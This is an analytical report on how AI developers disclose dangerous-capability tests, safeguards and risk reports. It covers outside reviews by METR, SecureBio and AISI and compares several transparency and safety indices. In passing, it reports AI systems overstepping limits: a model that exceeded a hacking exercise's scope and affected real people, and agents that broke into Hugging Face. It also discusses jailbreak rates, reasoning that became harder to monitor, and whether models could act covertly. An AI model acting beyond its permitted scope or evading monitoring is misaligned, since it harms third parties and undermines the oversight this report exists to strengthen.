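Readers need different evidence for a claim about safeguards. They need to know which requests the filters should block, whether the filters run all the time, how hard skilled testers tried to get past them and how often the testers succeeded. As the falsification condition, the company should state what rate of successful attacks would have stopped or delayed the release.

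To interpret a refusal rate, readers need to know which requests the developer counted as harmful. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak. Yet Stein-Perlman found that the model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. Stein-Perlman allows that xAI may have designed its safeguards to be narrow.

Security claims need the same care. Anthropic's security standard did not require protection against insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic added this exception just before it had to meet the standard. Many outside attackers could hack an insider's account, so the exception may cover much more than disloyal staff.

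STREAM's first version requires a company to state which safeguards were active during a capability test, but not how well they work. Red-teaming, the usual way to find out, is outside its scope. A card could therefore get a full score for documenting an ability that the company already concedes, without giving any evidence that the safeguards in the company's safety case work.

Safeguards can also change after the report comes out. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it cut the number of blocks by about 85% but still barred work that could be used for good or harm, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the new model had "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5. The summary doesn't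 specify whether this means the safeguards at launch or those from August.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Claims that a model lacks an ability still matter, because a company whose models have crossed one threshold has to argue that they remain below the next. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

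Anthropic became less certain during 2026 that its models were below CB-2. In June, it called its judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On September 1, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic noted that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses were in effect a rule-out condition, because Anthropic reasons that a model with them can't fully stand in for a scarce expert.

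Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous risk report. Readers who compare judgements from different months therefore need to check which version of the threshold applied.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, it again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main biology results from the card. In one exercise, people used the model on research tasks about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths.

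Some results suggest that the model helped a great deal. Graders estimated that work done with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are estimates of what would have happened without the model, which are weaker evidence than results from a comparison group.

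Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weaknesses. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A team of bacteriophage experts submitted the highest-rated report, which suggests that users' expertise still mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty and which technical details were important.

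This evidence fits the conclusion fairly well, since CB-2 is about replacing experts, not just saving them time. The feasibility score is the weakest point. Anthropic disclosed that teams had significant operational problems, which it attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If those problems lowered the scores, a team with better software might have produced more feasible plans with the same model.

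Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have shown that it had. Anthropic could have stated, for example, that a feasibility score of 6 from a team without specialists would have led it to reconsider. Mowshowitz worries more that each model brings a modest improvement, and each time the company decides that the improvement isn't enough to cross the threshold. Somebody may eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and Mowshowitz is "not convinced" that Anthropic's method would catch that in advance. Publishing a condition for reconsidering wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic caught it, but would make it harder for the standard to drift upwards as models improve.

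Anthropic uses a more definite threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. In the Opus 5.5 card, it said that its internal measures did not show such a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic may not be measuring exactly the same thing, but outsiders at least have a specific figure to dispute.

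Dates can also help readers estimate how long reviewers had. METR (2026) dated its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 to September 23, which was 47 days before the release. But METR assessed AI research ability, so this doesn't show how long Anthropic's biology reviewers had.

### The newest OpenAI and Google reports

OpenAI now publishes more of its reasoning than it did for o3, including its indicative thresholds. It also marks some biology tests in the GPT-6.2 card as only informational, which meets part of STREAM's criterion on what a score can show.

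OpenAI's treatment of refusals also affects what the Astra tests can rule out. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that counting refusals as successes is a choice about which error to prefer, even though it looks like a technical method. OpenAI would rather overestimate a model's ability than miss it, which is a defensible choice, as Martino Lena says.

The generous count is also the right choice for ruling out an ability, because a model that falls short even on that count probably lacks the ability. Astra fell short only on ProtocolQA, and only narrowly, so the other three laboratory tests can't show that it lacks expert-level skill.

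Martino Lena gives another example from the same card. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and treated its underlying alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, as the main safeguard. OpenAI also said that it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning. That is close to a falsification condition, although readers would need to know how OpenAI measures the loss and how much would count.

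Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash discloses much less. The card's comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro could work as a rule-out condition if Google showed that the new model was no better at the dangerous tasks. But the card omits scores from the extra cybersecurity tests, so readers can't trace Google's conclusion to a result or tell what result would have changed it.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to run its own evaluations. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to justify, among other things, their criteria for accepting a level of risk. But Martino Lena points out that the Code leaves them considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Lena proposes that the Commission's AI Office keep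 a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, so that they would have to explain each one and outsiders could compare their answers.

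## Outside review and withheld evidence

Developers can't publish everything about their tests, because some details would help attackers or competitors. Two proposals from 2025 try to allow outside scrutiny while keeping those details secret. STREAM relies on an independent body to check the withheld details and provide an attestation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers by how widely developers should share it.

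### A dangerous question under each scheme

Suppose one of Anthropic's 33 private bioweapons questions names a real virus and asks why a laboratory procedure has failed. Anthropic could meet STREAM's minimum for sample questions by publishing the question and answer with the virus's name and other dangerous parts blacked out. If that revealed too much, Anthropic could instead show the original to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and say so in the system card. Anthropic would lose no points as long as AISI publicly confirmed that it had seen and checked the question.

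The Forum would put different versions of the question in different tiers.

| Tier | Who has access | Other contents | The virus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Outline of methods, main findings, human scores, limitations | A version without the virus's name |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, interpretation of results, outline of elicitation | The original, unless it is too hazardous even for this group |
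| Private | The developer, evaluators and government bodies that need it for a decision | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data | The full set of 33 |

Readers would probably see much the same redacted question under either scheme. They would learn less about the original under the Forum's scheme, because it doesn't ask developers to disclose who has seen the withheld material. A reader couldn't tell whether government biologists had checked a private test or whether nobody outside the company had. Attestation solves that problem only if an independent body is willing to vouch for the test in public.

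The schemes disagree about whether a company should publish how it interprets its scores. STREAM asks developers to publish the results they would treat as evidence of danger, while the Frontier Model Forum would mostly keep detailed interpretation within trusted networks. The Forum would treat elicitation details the same way, although it acknowledges that many experts want them made public. A company could therefore follow its industry body's advice and score badly on STREAM. If it had already shared the material with a government institute, it might need only a public statement from the institute to recover the lost points.

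The Forum also lets companies vary how much they publish depending on the results. Some experts it consulted want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but the public would get the least evidence about the most dangerous models. By August 2025, four leading companies had conceded that their best models might help people make bioweapons, so the exception could cover much of what outsiders most want to check.

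Developers sometimes leave out information that would probably be safe to publish. The Forum recommends publishing human scores because they are important for interpreting results and probably wouldn't increase the risk. Three months after the Forum made this recommendation, Google, which is a member, left human scores out of its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What readers need to know about outside testers

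Companies hire outside testers to confirm their claims, add independent methods and supplement their own expertise, according to the Frontier Model Forum's technical report on third-party assessments (2025). A virologist who writes questions under a company's direction adds expertise but doesn't independently check the company's claims. Readers therefore need to know what the testers did and on what terms. Staufer and colleagues found in their Audit Cards survey that reporting was weakest on these points.

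AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers these terms. SecureBio helped develop the standard and has published how it applies it, along with some rules of its own.

| Subject | SecureBio's stated practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Requests a version close to the one the company will release and another without safety filters or safety training; reports which it received and whether that was enough |
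| Time | Reports how long it had access, and how any shortage probably affected its judgement |
| Payment | Asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others; reports which; never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Analysis | Chooses the methods and controls the interpretation and write-up |
| Redactions | Lets developers remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings; reports whether redactions materially affect its conclusions |
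| Publication | Where disclosure is appropriate, publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, and corrects its errors |

The rule on redactions is especially useful because without it, a developer could hide a bad result by calling it confidential, and readers would have no way of knowing.

SecureBio also keeps some material from the developers. It shares one set of tasks with nobody and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest, which could mean they saw the other tasks in training. It reports only summary scores, so that companies can't tell which tasks to improve on.

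These are SecureBio's own descriptions of its practices and don't prove that it always follows them. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra is encouraging, since it describes both variants that SecureBio received. SecureBio also has a commercial interest in good relations with developers, several of which license its tests. A developer that dislikes a critical report can hire someone else next time, even if no single payment depends on the result. Disclosure lets readers take this incentive into account but doesn't remove it.

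SecureBio publishes its findings separately so that companies can't present them out of context. It has released a report on GPT-5.5 and cites GPT-5.6 Sol as a later example of a model it assessed before release.

A system card could accurately quote METR's (2026) judgement of Claude Mythos 5 but leave out two caveats. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR also wrote that these tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that Anthropic had supplied "a small amount" of the supporting evidence.

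Separate publication also lets readers compare a tester's account of an incident with the developer's. On August 4, 2026, AISI published a report on concerning behaviour by Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report by AISI. Anthropic disclosed that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and that the cyber safeguards on its general-release models were off. Readers need both details to judge what the incident implies about the product customers use.

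### Risk reports in use

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but they can issue a risk report at any time and cover several models in it. Anthropic issued its first risk report, a pilot, in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

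Anthropic has since issued two full Risk Reports, in February and August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the usual interval between such reports as three to six months. The second report, which is 186 pages long, covers two models that Anthropic had not released, including one called Model 2 that its staff were using heavily. Outsiders would not normally get a system card for such a model, so the report partly fills the gap in reporting on in-house models.

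Anthropic also revised earlier judgements in the August report. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which SiliconANGLE attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also changed its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found a gap in its filters that it had overlooked for eleven months. It couldn't have disclosed the gap in a system card on release day because it didn't yet know about it.

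The misalignment section includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review may have caught mistakes in the argument, but it can't replace an outside review because the report is about Claude models.

METR has reviewed several of these documents.

| Date of review | What METR reviewed | What METR saw | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
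| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February report | The report, plus non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Best guess that the risk was low; evidence far from adequate |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | A private version of the report, plus extensive non-public data | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

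In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted version and other non-public evidence.

In its May review, METR (2026) criticized parts of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to reveal much about the overall risk. In its view, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it fully.

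METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounts for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and it recommends the original. Publishing both is a good practice for other reviewers to copy, because readers who see only the corrected version of a report can't tell how many problems the first version had.

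### METR's review of the misalignment section

Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August report around eight claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company could probably prevent catastrophic harm if some misalignment existed. Separate claims are easier to review than a general assurance because a critic can accept one and reject another.

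Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

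They reached this conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument that a model isn't able to cause a catastrophe weakens with each more capable successor, and Anthropic would then need stronger evidence that its training and safeguards work.

METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If Anthropic would have rated the risk "low" even when it was higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk was low.

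The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but readers of the public report needed to know that they made the monitoring look weaker.

A bare attestation might not have revealed that the withheld examples weakened the company's case, because an independent body could truthfully confirm that it had seen them without saying so. Missing evidence can change a risk report's conclusion, so a reviewer also needs to be free to publish an opinion of that evidence.

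Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic gave feedback before publication, METR made minor changes, such as clearer wording and an improvement to its methodology, but didn't change any of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing a critical review to appear. However, a veto makes a collection of published reviews hard to interpret, because readers don't know whether the company blocked any others.

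### More access and more redactions

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the review before METR got much better access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic provided computers and office space and gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

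METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a high-access assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic thought they hadn't, although it was less confident of this than before.

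In a companion document from the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

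The table at least shows readers what kinds of evidence they are missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders might well have interpreted that evidence differently.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned against relying on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Rival companies could then learn which safety practices work, and scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones.

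Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some commercial information. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. The redactions in November went much further. Anthropic's reason for them is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy, because faster AI development elsewhere could be dangerous. But the same reasoning could keep outsiders from seeing nearly all the best evidence about how much AI is speeding up its own development.

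### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

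METR's reviews are some evidence against the first objection. METR publicly identified an arithmetical error in one Anthropic report and called the evidence in another far from adequate, which a merely friendly reviewer would have been unlikely to do. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four reviews in the table. The risk may have been low in each case, but these reviews don't show how the arrangement would work if METR thought a model was too dangerous to use.

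The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. More developers will face questions about independence when they hire outside auditors, as they have promised to do under a White House accord.

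### Differences between companies

Anthropic leads the other developers on outside review of its risk reports, but OpenAI's models have also had substantial outside testing with public results. The table lists the published examples found for the four companies with the most outside scrutiny, though it may miss some.

| Company | Outside findings in the testers' own words | Outside reviews of the company's own risk reports |
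|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR on Mythos 5 and 5.2; AISI on Mythos 5 | Two reports on sabotage; sections of both full Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | SecureBio on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra; METR on the Hugging Face break-in | None found |
| Google | METR's joint report on four companies | None found |
| Meta | METR's joint report on four companies | None found |

In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) also lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

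METR's joint *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covers Anthropic and OpenAI. It assesses the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies would deliberately cause harm. All four let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions.

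This was a considerable step for Google and Meta, whose own reports are often short. But METR answered its own question about the companies and did not check an argument that Google or Meta had already made in public. Its work therefore does little to show whether Google was right to find Gemini 3.5 Flash safe to release.

Even Anthropic's outside reviews are incomplete. METR's published reviews of the full Risk Reports cover the sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the one on chemical and biological weapons. Attestation would be especially useful for that section because so much of the evidence is too dangerous to publish. The reviewers would need expertise in biology, which SecureBio has.

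## Company scores from transparency and safety indices, and why they disagree

Several groups outside the industry score AI companies as a whole, and their results are hard to reconcile. Anthropic gets 46 out of 100 in one transparency assessment and about 80% in another, a C+ for safety, and 34% for its safety framework. xAI ranks near the top in one of these assessments and at or near the bottom in two others.

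The scorings cover much more than reports of dangerous-capability tests, so a company's total can hide how well it reports them.

### Points for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company's disclosures about its flagship model with 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company says who owns the computers used to train the model. Each yes earns one point.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Seven companies wrote their own answers, and the team compiled answers for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then object or disclose more, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this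 stage.

The table shows the frontier developers. The last column shows how many points each earned on the 14 indicators about capabilities, risks and safeguards, which most closely match the contents of a system card. These counts come from the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each topic.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 | Who wrote the 2025 report | Capabilities, risks and safeguards (of 14) |
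|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company | 4 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 32 | New | Index team | 4 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | – | 26 | New | Index team | 2 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team | 2 |
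| xAI | Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | New | Index team | 1 |

OpenAI has a lower total than Google but twice as many points in the last column. Anthropic is also well ahead of Google in that column, and both companies were well ahead of Google in the STREAM scoring of the same generation of models. This agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also helped write STREAM.

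The total scores mostly reflect subjects other than evaluation reporting, so OpenAI could double the length of its biology chapter without gaining a point. For example, 34 indicators cover what went into making the model, such as training data, computing power and cost, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned more than three points on them.

IBM's total of 95 was the highest in the index's history, and it earned all five points for disclosure about risks. But the risk results in its report are scores for seven harms, such as violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. None is specifically about weapons or hacking. A company can therefore get full marks for disclosing risks without reporting the kind of test that STREAM covers. (The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, which Wan and colleagues disclose. They also publish the report behind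 each company's score, so readers can check it.)

The findings on test methods are more useful for this report than the total scores. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Google probably missed that point because it published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

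Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could repeat. Developers have a fair reason to withhold weapons tests, since the prompts may be dangerous, but that reason doesn't apply to tests of ordinary harms. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well their safeguards worked, but none released enough for outsiders to repeat those tests.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This gap affects even scores that are otherwise fully documented. OpenAI's later warning about GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench result is helpful, but readers can't work out from it how much of the score to discount.

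### Grades from an expert panel

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, research papers, news reports and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the domains relevant to their expertise, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

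The Risk Assessment domain bears most directly on system cards. It covers dangerous-capability tests, how openly companies describe their elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. The other domains include subjects such as whistleblowing and military use, which affect the overall grade but have little to do with how a company reports its tests.

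| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
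| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic has come first in all four editions, but no company has scored above a C+ overall. OpenAI and Google improved during 2025 and then levelled off or slipped. Meta has risen from an F to a D+, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions.

Some grade changes reflect only small differences in score. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a D- is worth 0.7, and FLI appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. News coverage such as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) tends to focus on the overall ranking, which can give these differences too much weight.

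The panel that gave Google a C+ for Risk Assessment could consider everything Google had published, including its separate safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, along with its survey answers. That may be why the grade seems generous beside Google's short model cards. Reed and colleagues counted only what was in one earlier card. The two results are compatible if Google does more testing than its cards describe.

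FLI publishes the evidence it gave the panel but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C+ or split between B+ and D+. FLI can't verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Two indicators in the Information Sharing domain measure whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be completely open about its tests and still score badly on the second.

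### Scoring by language models

The first two indices take a lot of work. Wan and colleagues spent a year on theirs. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automatically scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3.

Their software searches the web for documentation on one topic at a time, such as jailbreaks. Three language models read the results and label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The software takes the majority label for each topic and combines these labels into a score out of 100. Safety evaluations are worth 25 points, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20, and training data 15.

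Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found information about how to use a model under 97 different headings. A person comparing hundreds of such documents would spend much of the time looking for the right section, which is a good reason to automate the work.

The software gave xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Documentation was particularly poor on whether models deceive people, a topic worth four points per model. Together, 50 models lost 148 of the 200 available points on it.

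Mamirov and colleagues don't compare the software's labels with human judgements. They also don't say how many points the label "mentioned" is worth, or what happens if the three language models choose three different labels. They describe 23 topics in the text but list 36 in their table. They recognise that companies might write to raise their scores, and argue that asking for substantive detail makes this harder, but a company could still meet that requirement with a long description of a weak test.

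### Scoring promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades what twelve companies promise to do in their safety frameworks, not their system cards or risk reports. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it published a score, supporting quotes, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

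Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 51%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. This also weakens system cards, because a company can't easily show that a result is below a threshold it never defined.

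Even so, the scores are a poor measure of reporting, because a company could have an excellent framework and publish no test results. Stelling and colleagues caution that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

The same evidence can also produce marks that look very different. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, but its panel gave Anthropic a B-, which looks respectable next to SaferAI's 34%. Anthropic revised its framework between the two assessments, but the choice of scale probably explains much of the difference. Because the assessments overlap, Anthropic's first place in both is weaker evidence that it leads than it would be if the two groups had worked separately.

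### Why xAI scores 80%, 14 and an F

The scores differ most for xAI. Meta and Anthropic are useful comparisons because the automated system gave all three companies about the same score.

| Scoring | Evidence about xAI | Who judged | xAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues, December 2025 | Web documentation, probably including Grok 4.1 | Three language models | About 80% | About 80% | About 80% |
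| Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Grok 3 | Two researchers per indicator | 14 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 46 of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Public evidence up to June 3, 2026 | Expert panel | F overall, D- for Risk Assessment | D+ for both | C+ for both |

The two transparency scorings probably disagree because they weight subjects differently. The Transparency Index has many indicators on training data and computing power, about which xAI discloses almost nothing, and the automated system gives those subjects less weight.

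But this can't explain the gap, because xAI did no better on safety in the Transparency Index. Its 14 points came from these subjects:

| Subject | Points for xAI |
|---|---|
| Release of the model, including its terms of use and change log | 4 of 8 |
| Policy on the model's behaviour | 3 of 4 |
| Acceptable use policy | 3 of 5 |
| Safeguards for products and outside developers | 2 of 5 |
| Capabilities | 1 of 4 |
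| Computing power | 1 of 9 |
| Risks, and safeguards in the model itself | 0 of 10 |

The automated system gives 45 of its 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, so xAI needed at least 25 of those points to reach 80%. The system must therefore have counted, correctly or not, a lot of safety information that the Transparency Index didn't credit. Giving safety more weight in the Transparency Index would have lowered xAI's score there and widened the disagreement.

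Some of that information may have been new. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 because they asked about each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues cite a Grok 4.1 model card dated November 17, 2025, which they say concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. They don't say which xAI models are among their 50, but if Grok 4.1 was one of them, part of the gap reflects a real improvement in what xAI published.

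Meta's scores suggest that a newer model doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama 4 was Meta's model in the Transparency Index, and Mamirov and colleagues also name it as an example from their dataset. Wan and colleagues gave Meta one point out of ten for the model's risks and safeguards. The software gave Meta about 80% overall, which again requires at least 25 of the 45 safety points. Meta's average may include other models, but they are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

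The scores may also depend on who read the documents and what they accepted as disclosure. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent as a research assistant on six companies, including xAI. It was good at searching, and for each company it found information on 8 to 17 indicators that the human team had missed. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and the team often needed considerable expertise to tell the difference. Mamirov and colleagues describe no human check of this kind. Their software also reads blog posts, and they don't mention a rule excluding posts by outsiders, so an article about someone jailbreaking Grok might have counted as documentation of jailbreaks.

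A generous reader and a strict one could also judge the same page differently. A language model could easily score xAI's published refusal rates for Grok 4 as specific and detailed, while a safety expert would first want to know which requests xAI counted as harmful.

FLI's F for xAI partly reflects failing grades for governance, existential safety and current harms. The panel gave xAI a D- for Risk Assessment and a D for Information Sharing. FLI criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's dangerous-capability tests, including a lack of data on AI research, and said that xAI had no procedure linking breaches of its thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI could document a narrow set of tests thoroughly and still deserve a D- on those grounds. It also didn't answer FLI's survey this time, so the panel had less information.

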